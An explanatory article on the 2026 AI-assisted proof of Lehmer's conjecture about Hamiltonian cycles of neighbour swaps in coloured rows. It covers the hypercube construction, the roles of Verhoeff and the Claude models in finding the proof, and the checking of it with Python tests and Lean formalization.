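The theorem includes two-colour signatures with even multiplicities, which Verhoeff had already settled in 2017. Only rung and descent stitches occur there, because the only possible mixed domino is 01. (The preprint says at one point that with two colours the rung stitches form the whole tree. This is a slip, as its own drawing of (4,2) includes a descent stitch.)

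### The construction for (4,2)

Three of the fifteen arrangements of (4,2) are stutters. The other twelve each have one double, 00, and two mixed dominoes, so they form three squares.

| Skeleton | Cycle around the square |
|---|---|
| 00/01/01 | 000101, 000110, 001010, 001001 |
| 01/00/01 | 010001, 010010, 100010, 100001 |
| 01/01/00 | 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100 |

The first two squares belong to the root family, since their last domino is mixed. The third square forms its own family, with the double 00 after its rightmost mixed domino.

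To connect the first two, remove the last domino. The shorter rows contain three 0s and one 1, and they form two hypercubes, one consisting of 0001 and 0010 and the other of 0100 and 1000. The tree for them is the single across swap 0010 – 0100. Putting 01 and 10 behind it gives the rung stitch, whose hypercube edges are 001001 – 001010 and 010001 – 010010. Replacing these by the across swaps 001001 – 010001 and 001010 – 010010 merges the two squares into a cycle of eight:

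000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 100010, 100001, 010001, 001001.

The descent stitch for the third square starts at 010100. Swapping the fourth and fifth objects gives 010010, which is in the second square. The hypercube edges of the stitch swap the first domino, so they are 010100 – 100100 and 010010 – 100010. Both are still available. The first is in the third square, and the second is the step after 010010 in the cycle of eight. Replacing them by 010100 – 010010 and 100100 – 100010 gives

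000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, 001001,

which contains all twelve non-stutters and closes with a swap of the third and fourth objects. The middle square took part in both mergers. It lost a rung and another edge, which met at 010010, and two across swaps have taken their place.

Verhoeff's 2017 construction gave the same cycle, starting from a different arrangement, because the twelve non-stutters have only one Hamiltonian cycle. Five of them have only two neighbours among the others, so a Hamiltonian cycle must use both edges at each of these five, and those edges determine the rest of the cycle. Larger signatures allow much more freedom in choosing both the free arrangements and the cycles of the hypercubes.

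### Earlier uses of the method

Most of the proof's components were already known. Besides Gray codes and the merging of parallel edges, Verhoeff names a 1989 theorem by John Conway, Neil Sloane and Allan Wilks as a precedent for both the back-and-forth cycles and merging along a tree. The theorem is about reflection groups, a class of symmetry groups that includes the orderings of n different objects under neighbour swaps. As Korsh and colleagues explain, it shows that every finite reflection group has a Gray code whose steps are the group's basic reflections.

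*Gray Codes in Music Theory* (Vaccaro 2020), a master's thesis that uses the theorem to find chord progressions, fully proves a slightly more general version. This version covers moves that undo themselves when repeated, as swaps do. In a diagram of the moves, a line joins two moves whenever the order in which we make them matters. If the diagram has no closed loop, a Hamiltonian cycle exists. For neighbour swaps of different objects, the diagram is a simple chain, because only overlapping swaps affect each other.

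The proof sets one move aside and puts orderings in the same group if the other moves connect them. By induction, each group has a cycle. The move set aside leads from one group to another. Combined with a second move that does not affect it, it forms a square with one edge in each of the two groups. Vaccaro merges the cycles one after another at such squares. For a row of independent switches, the same procedure builds a cycle in a cube from two squares, and then one in a four-dimensional hypercube from two cubes.

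In that setting all the groups are copies of each other and can have the same cycle, so an edge that one group uses is available in all of them. With repeated colours, the groups differ. The hypercubes of (2,2,2,2) have dimensions from zero to four. Those of dimension zero have no cycle and must stay out of the route, and a tree has to reach all the others without using any edge twice.

A more recent example of merging along a tree is the middle levels theorem. It concerns rows of 2n + 1 binary digits in which either n or n + 1 digits are 1, with one digit changing at each step. Mathematicians had been looking for a Hamiltonian cycle through these rows since the 1980s. Mütze found the first proof, which took 40 pages, and *A Short Proof of the Middle Levels Theorem* (Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo, 2017) gave a much shorter one. The shorter proof first covers all the rows with separate cycles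 and then joins the cycles using carefully chosen hexagons. Each hexagon has two edges on one cycle and one on another, and replacing these three edges with the hexagon's other three merges the two cycles. Squares cannot be used because two rows with n ones have at most one common neighbour.

The hexagons of Gregor and colleagues must also share no edges, and much of their proof goes into finding such a set. The corresponding step for coloured rows is the tree of non-touching across swaps. To Verhoeff's knowledge, the tree, the condition on free arrangements and the resulting proof of the all-even theorem are all new.

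## How the proof was found with AI models

Verhoeff spent about six months working on a first proof with a series of AI models. The published proof, the project's second, takes fewer than 30 pages, while the first was several times as long. Verhoeff describes the work in the acknowledgments of the 2026 preprint and in a note on authorship. Eindhoven University of Technology gave an account in a press release on 8 October 2026. IO+ published an article based on the release the next day, and Baijens (2026) summarised it for Dutch readers in *AI in de wiskunde*. The accounts agree in outline but differ on some details.

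### A challenge in the spring of 2026

Anton Bakker, the first person Verhoeff thanks in the preprint, challenged him to take up Lehmer's problem again. "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well," Bakker said. Verhoeff did not believe it. AI had seemed immature at research-level mathematics two years earlier, and he told IO+ that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was still making very basic mistakes in December 2025. But he found a discussion with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 surprisingly mature, and he carried on.

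The preprint dates Bakker's challenge to March, "when Opus 4.7 appeared", but according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the model came out on 16 April. IO+ reports that Opus 4.7 had proved able to work as an advanced assistant by May, which fits an April release. Either Bakker issued the challenge in March, a few weeks before the model came out, or Verhoeff has the month slightly wrong. March fits better with the "some six months" that Verhoeff gives for the work that followed, because Opus 5.5 came out little more than five months after Opus 4.7.

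### Six months on the old plan

Verhoeff worked with five Claude models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. They followed the general plan from 2017, sorting the arrangements by their last colours, and specified in advance which edges to use for the mergers.

Prescribing edges makes the proof harder, because each prescribed edge must remain after all the mergers that build the cycle for the longer row. The proof also needs many cases, because the argument depends on the number of odd multiplicities, the colours at the end of the row, and whether a shorter row belongs to one of the exceptional families.

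Verhoeff writes in the preprint's conclusion that no "availability hypothesis, counting condition, or finite search" remains in the new proof. His wording suggests that the long proof needed all three. Presumably it assumed that certain edges were still available, used a count to show that there were enough of them, and settled small signatures by computer.

Progress was slow, but after about six months the long proof was complete, together with a Lean version of more than 100,000 lines. The preprint gives the proof's length as almost 200 pages, while IO+ gives it as around 150. The two figures may describe different drafts, but outsiders cannot check the length because Verhoeff has not published the long proof. The order of events matters more for the credit. Before Opus 5.5 came out, Verhoeff had already worked with AI models on a human plan to produce a computer-checked proof of Lehmer's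 conjecture.

### A simple proof from scratch

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). According to the preprint, Bakker then asked it to find a simple proof from scratch and had one within a couple of hours. IO+ and Baijens write that Verhoeff made the request, but both articles are based on the press release, so they count as one source. The preprint is more specific, as Verhoeff thanks Bakker in it for doing this. Bakker probably made the request, and the press release probably simplified the story.

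Opus 5.5 was asked for a simple proof, which was a different task from the one the earlier models had worked on. It was not given the long proof as a starting point, so it did not have to sort by last colours or use prescribed edges. The preprint describes a study phase in which Opus 5.5 surveyed "untried representations", meaning ways of describing the arrangements that nobody had yet used on the problem. To know which ones were untried, the model must have had some information about the earlier attempts, so "from scratch" probably meant only that it did not have the text of the long proof.

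The survey led to the two central ideas, the division into hypercubes and the tree of non-touching swaps. Verhoeff had suggested in 2017 that structures like hypercubes might replace partial orders. Hypercubes are also much smaller than the groups of the old plan. For (2,2,2,2), the largest starting cycles have 16 arrangements instead of 360, which is few enough to choose each cycle edge by edge.

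The published proof keeps part of the old plan. When one multiplicity is odd, the last object has no domino partner, and the proof still groups the arrangements by the colour of that object. For (4,2,3) this gives three cycles, of 408, 560 and 280 arrangements, which take only two mergers to join. The first cycle comes from the all-even theorem, so its edges are known. The other two come from Stachowiak's theorem, which doesn't specify their edges. The long proof had tried to control the edges inside such cycles. The published proof instead merges at arrangements where every Hamiltonian cycle has to use a suitable edge, so any cycles that the theorem supplies will do.

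The preprint is dated 30 September, eight days after the release of Opus 5.5. By 9 October, IO+ had also reported a new Lean version of around 35,000 lines, about a third as long as the old one.

### Who did what

Verhoeff is the article's only named author. The authorship note divides the work on the published proof as follows.

| Contributor | Part in the published proof |
|---|---|
| Tom Verhoeff | Chose the direction, had the final say on the mathematics and the text, oversaw the AI sessions and answers for the result |
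| Claude Opus 5.5 | Found the two central ideas, then developed and audited the proof |
| Aristotle, a system from the AI company Harmonic | Wrote the hypercube proof and Stachowiak's construction in Lean |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model | Connected the separate Lean packages, wrote the Python programs and prepared the article |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran on Spike-1, the university's supercomputer. Verhoeff told IO+ that this computing power made it possible to work quickly enough through repeated rounds in which a person checked the model's output and asked it a new question.

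That description is hard to reconcile with the same article's remark that "the shorter proof was produced autonomously". The Dutch version, IO+'s *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot grootmeester* (2026), also has "autonoom geleverd", so the word is not a translation error. In the preprint, by contrast, Verhoeff supervises every session while Opus 5.5 develops and audits the proof in successive multi-agent rounds, in which several copies of a model work on a task.

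The two accounts seem to describe different stages. Opus 5.5 worked alone in the sense that no one gave it the hypercubes or the tree of swaps. Verhoeff contrasted this with the long proof, which "was developed in close collaboration with me". He then directed further rounds of work to turn the ideas into a finished article. The published text is not the model's first version, since it derives the proof again in the article's notation. It is less certain how much existed after the first few hours. The preprint reports a proof at that point, while IO+ mentions only two new core ideas.

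The acknowledgments credit Claude Opus 5.5 with finding and developing the article's main proof, Verhoeff with the reformulated conjecture and the two-colour theorem, and Stachowiak with the theorem for two or more odd multiplicities. The authorship note does not credit the five earlier Claude models, because the article does not use the long proof they helped to write.

### From March to September

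Verhoeff told IO+ that he had made the same request in March, but that it "yielded nothing useful". He took the difference in results as evidence that the mathematical abilities of AI models are advancing at a remarkable pace.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. If Verhoeff is right that the failed attempt was in March, the model was older than Opus 4.7, but if that date is a few weeks off, it may have been Opus 4.7 itself. Other things may also have changed between the two attempts. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Verhoeff had already used Fable 5.1. So a model of similar general strength had worked on Lehmer's problem without producing the short proof, although it had been helping with the long one. Opus 5.5 may be better at mathematics than Anthropic's description implies. Fable 5.1 might also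 have found the hypercubes if someone had asked it to forget the plan and start again. Anyone with access to the older models could test this by giving them the September request, since the models' training ended before the proof appeared.

The problem was also unusually well prepared by 2026. Verhoeff had decided in 2017 where the detours should go, and Stachowiak's theorem had narrowed the signatures that still needed a proof. A program can test an idea on small signatures in seconds. The hypercubes depend heavily on this preparation, because the dominoes were already part of the definition of a stutter, and removing the stutters removes exactly the single-point hypercubes. If the detours had gone elsewhere, the remaining arrangements would not have divided so neatly into hypercubes.

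The step from stutters to hypercubes looks short in hindsight, but Verhoeff did not take it in the nine years after 2017, nor did Opperman in a thesis devoted to the problem, nor did the five models that helped with the long proof. Their failure to find it is better evidence of Opus 5.5's ability than its speed. Opus 5.5 found a description of the problem in which most of the cases disappear, rather than working through more cases than its predecessors. Mathematicians usually regard finding such a description as the creative part of the work. Still, this is one success on a problem that relatively few people had worked on, so it is weak evidence of how often the same request would succeed on other open questions.

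The dates also don't reliably show when AI first had this ability, because Verhoeff used only publicly available models and companies have stronger ones they haven't released. Axios reported that Anthropic conceded, when it released Opus 4.7 in April, that the model did not match its unreleased Mythos. An unreleased model might have found the short proof months earlier if anyone had asked it to.

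### Verhoeff on teaching, research and OpenAI's release

Verhoeff expects AI to change mathematics far more deeply than the calculator did in the 1970s or computer algebra systems did in the 1980s. Those tools carry out a calculation that a person has chosen, whereas Opus 5.5 chose the approach. Verhoeff argues that universities, including Eindhoven, have to rethink how they teach mathematics and do research, and "cannot afford to simply let things take their course".

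In the same week, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. Verhoeff was much less enthusiastic about these. Verhoeff told IO+ that almost nothing on the list looked familiar, let alone understandable to a wider audience, and called it "truly esoteric". Verhoeff had also heard that the results were not written up very accessibly, and questioned how publishing so many of them advances mathematics.

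Lehmer's conjecture was not in the release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, had 37 groups of results in combinatorics as of 7 October. The group closest to Lehmer's problem concerns Barnette's conjecture, about Hamiltonian cycles on solids with three edges at every corner and an even number of sides on every face. The truncated octahedron formed by the orderings of four different objects is one of these solids.

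Judging by the same list, "esoteric" seems too harsh. The list includes the result that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours, which a schoolchild can understand. It also includes the Unique Games Conjecture, which is famous among theoretical computer scientists.

Verhoeff's doubt about what mathematicians can do with so many results at once is harder to answer. In notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". By 9 October, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, had the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs". The person who had to judge the AI's work on Lehmer's problem had studied it for years and could recognise a simpler proof as an improvement, but few of the problems in a release of that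 size can have had such a reader.

Other Dutch mathematicians were still taking in the news a month later. Vox magazine's *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (2026) describes the profession as "hit amidships" by AI and says the computing behind OpenAI's release probably cost millions of dollars, but its headline quotes the view that the world may soon need more mathematicians.

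## How the proof was checked by computer

Verhoeff's project checked the proof in two ways. A Python program called nswap follows the proof's instructions to build the cycles for particular signatures, then tests them. A formal version of the proof covers all signatures. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. AI systems wrote both the Python and the Lean code.

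### Tests on small signatures

Verhoeff submitted nswap with the preprint. It has about 5,400 lines, plus another 3,800 for the tests, and needs only Python's standard library.

For each signature, a separate checker lists the non-stutters and uses the swap rule to work out which of them are neighbours. It then follows the cycle nswap built, confirming that every non-stutter appears exactly once and that every step is a neighbour swap. Other tests check claims within the proof, such as that the across swaps in a tree never touch and that no two stitches use the same edge.

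The program builds its cycles without searching. A search, like the "naive" option in Opperman's code, might find a usable pair of edges where the written argument fails, so the test would pass despite the gap in the proof.

| What the tests covered | Range |
|---|---|
| Division of the proof into cases | 778 signatures, up to length 16 and eight colours |
| Complete cycles, built by the whole proof | 210 signatures with 531,918 non-stutters in all |
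| Hypercubes and trees of across swaps | 682 signatures of even length, up to length 10 |
| Signatures (2j,2,1) | j up to 6 |
| Two-colour paths and cycles | every signature up to length 14 |
| Stachowiak's cycles | 289 signatures with 1,575,778 arrangements in all |

For the 778 signatures, the program checks only that each one is either an exception or has zero, one, or at least two odd multiplicities, and that the proof has a construction for every signature that is not an exception.

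The run with complete cycles took about four seconds. It covered 66 signatures with no odd multiplicity, 40 with one and 104 with more, and the program correctly rejected 81 exceptions. The largest graph was that of (4,2,2,2), with 18,840 non-stutters. Of the 66 signatures with only even multiplicities, 56 have two colours and so need no root stitches. Only the other ten test the all-even construction in full.

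The 682 signatures of even length include every order of the multiplicities. The graphs of (4,2,2) and (2,2,4) are the same apart from the names of the colours, but the proof gives the two lowest-numbered colours a special role, so it builds different trees for the two signatures.

A separate run for Stachowiak's construction took about four and a half minutes. The 289 signatures include all those with three or four colours up to length 10. An exhaustive search confirmed that no Hamiltonian cycle exists for (2,1,1) or (4,1,1).

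Tests like these are good at finding mistakes. If a rule for choosing edges had mixed up two colours, the program would probably have failed on some short row, as Opperman's did on (2,2,1,1,1). The stitches that connect different families meet only squares and three-dimensional cubes, however long the row is, so most of the ways two stitches could clash should already occur in rows of eight or ten objects.

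Testing cannot prove the result for every signature, because there are infinitely many. Lehmer's own algorithm might have passed every test on rows of up to seven objects, but Opperman says it fails on longer rows.

### Three layers of Lean

The Lean development has about 37,700 lines.

| Layer | Lines | What it proves | What it takes as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube package | 10,800 | Cycles through the non-stutters when no multiplicity is odd, or exactly one | For one odd multiplicity: cycles exist when exactly two are odd |
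| Stachowiak package | 8,300 | The 1992 theorem, including all twelve of its lemmas | A path exists for two colours with odd multiplicities |
| Bridges | 18,700 | The missing two-colour path, the links between the packages, and the reduction to Lehmer paths | Nothing |

Stachowiak took the existence of the two-colour path from earlier work, and the Stachowiak package also assumes it. The bridges prove it using Verhoeff's two-colour induction, so Stachowiak's theorem and the theorem for one odd multiplicity both hold without unproved assumptions.

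The 2026 proof relies on Stachowiak's theorem for nearly every signature with an odd multiplicity. If Verhoeff had assumed the theorem in Lean without proof, an error in Stachowiak's paper could have undermined the new result.

Much of the third layer translates between definitions. The hypercube package defines arrangements, swaps and stutters in its own way, and the bridges prove that its definitions agree with the article's. Without such a proof, two correct packages could be incompatible because the same word meant slightly different things in each.

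### "No sorry" and three axioms

In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and later theorems can use the unproved statement as if it were established. Verhoeff reports that the development contains no sorry. That alone would not show that the proof is complete, because an author can also declare any statement to be an axiom, including the hard part of a proof. For example, the package *p_ne_np* on Reservoir, Lean's public registry, is advertised as a proof that P ≠ NP with "0 sorries, 2 axioms", although whether P equals NP is still an open problem.

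A Lean command lists all the axioms on which a theorem depends. Missing proofs show up there too, since Lean turns each one into an axiom, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. For the main theorem, the command lists only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic:

- **propext**: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere.
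- **Quot.sound**: if we group objects by a relation, related objects become equal in the new collection. Course notes by Lean Forward give the integers as an example of a collection built in this way.
- **Classical.choice**: if an object of some kind exists, we may pick one, even without a method for finding it. As Lean's *Axioms and Computation* points out, this principle has no computational meaning.

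None of the axioms used in the proof concerns coloured rows. The axiom of choice is not essential to the result, because the graphs in Lehmer's problem are finite and a computer could in principle find each cycle by trying every possibility. The axiom probably enters through Mathlib, Lean's general library of mathematics.

The proof includes two cycles written out in full, one of 28 arrangements for (2,2,1) and one of 84 for (2,2,2). Lean's kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, must have verified both itself, because relying on compiled code would have added another axiom to the short list.

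The command does not show the assumptions in a theorem's own statement. The hypercube package could pass with the same three axioms even if its theorem for one odd multiplicity still assumed that cycles exist for two. Readers therefore have to check the statement of the main theorem to confirm that no such assumption remains.

### Does the theorem say what it should?

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The problem also occurs in OpenAI's October release, where about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code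 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

If a wrong definition makes the theorem false, the mistake will be noticed because no proof of the theorem will compile. Suppose someone formalizing Lehmer's problem started the dominoes one place too late. The "stutters" in (2,2) would then be 0110 and 1001. Removing them would leave two separate lines, 0011–0101 and 1010–1100, so the required cycle would not exist.

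Mistakes that make the theorem easier are more dangerous. The table gives an example for each definition a reader needs to check.

| Definition | What it has to say | A mistake that would make the theorem easier |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | A row with each colour as often as the signature prescribes | Treating all the objects as different, which is the bell-ringers' problem |
| Neighbour swap | Two adjacent objects of different colours change places | Letting objects further apart change places, as in Ko's algorithm |
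| Stutter | Every domino is a double, with a single object last if the length is odd | Counting other arrangements as stutters, so that the cycle may omit them |
| Hamiltonian cycle | A closed route through every non-stutter exactly once | Letting the route miss some non-stutters, so that a single square would do |
| Exceptions | Two colours with an odd multiplicity, or (2k,1,1) in any order | Excluding every signature with one odd multiplicity, most of which were open |

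Other theorems in the development help to test the definition of a stutter. The bridges prove that the surplus of even arrangements equals the number of stutters (the parity count). If the definition wrongly included more arrangements, this equation would be false, and Lean would not accept a proof of it.

These definitions are unusually easy to check because they all concern finite rows of numbers. The AI company Axiom has formalized a theorem whose statement is harder to check, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, understanding that statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions.

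### From the main theorem to Lehmer paths

The main Lean theorem, reformulatedLehmer_of_cube, is Verhoeff's sharper conjecture about cycles in N(S). Lehmer's conjecture is about paths in G(S), so deriving it from Verhoeff's takes a further step.

The bridges contain Verhoeff's 2017 reduction, which makes that step by adding detours to the stutters. They also contain a proof that the number of swaps between any two stutters is a multiple of four, a stronger form of the distance result behind the reduction. The conclusion would be trivial without the limits on detours, so a reader would need to check that the definition of a Lehmer path includes them.

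The main theorem and the reduction together prove Lehmer's conjecture for every signature outside the exceptions. The Lean development also contains the Hamiltonian path of N(S) for two colours with an odd multiplicity, and the reduction applies to it in the same way.

For (2k,1,1), which has no stutters, the list from the ringers' sweep is already a Lehmer path. With only one colour there is one arrangement, so there is nothing to prove. Verhoeff combines the cases in the text of the preprint, so checking Lehmer's conjecture itself involves checking the reduction and the exceptions as well as the main theorem.

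### Running the Lean check again

Recompiling the Lehmer proof should be fairly easy because it is small. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, about 350 times as many as the Lehmer proof. According to Xena, an attempt to compile the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documents a much larger rebuild, with 175,187 modules compared with 80 in the hypercube and Stachowiak packages combined. Sutherland compiled every module, listed the proof's axioms and checked the proof with other kernels written independently of Lean's own.

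Verhoeff reports a successful build and the list of axioms. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter check with a tool called comparator. A person first writes a trusted "challenge" file that contains the definitions and the theorem but no proof. The tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem, and it can use several kernels. In the Lean community's chat archive, one user argued that challenge files should import nothing beyond Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target. Lehmer's conjecture suits this approach well because its definitions need little more than lists and counting.

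Using several kernels is helpful because Lean's own can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to the security firm VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, the bug affects all earlier versions of Lean 4, including 4.28.0, which Verhoeff's project uses.

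The fault gives little reason to doubt the Lehmer proof, because ordinary proof code is very unlikely to trigger it by accident. Readers who want to rule it out can check the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel that does not have the fault. Verhoeff's project is moving the code to a current version of Lean and plans to offer parts of it to Mathlib. The project includes a guide that links each mathematical statement to its formal counterpart, so readers can compare the two line by line.
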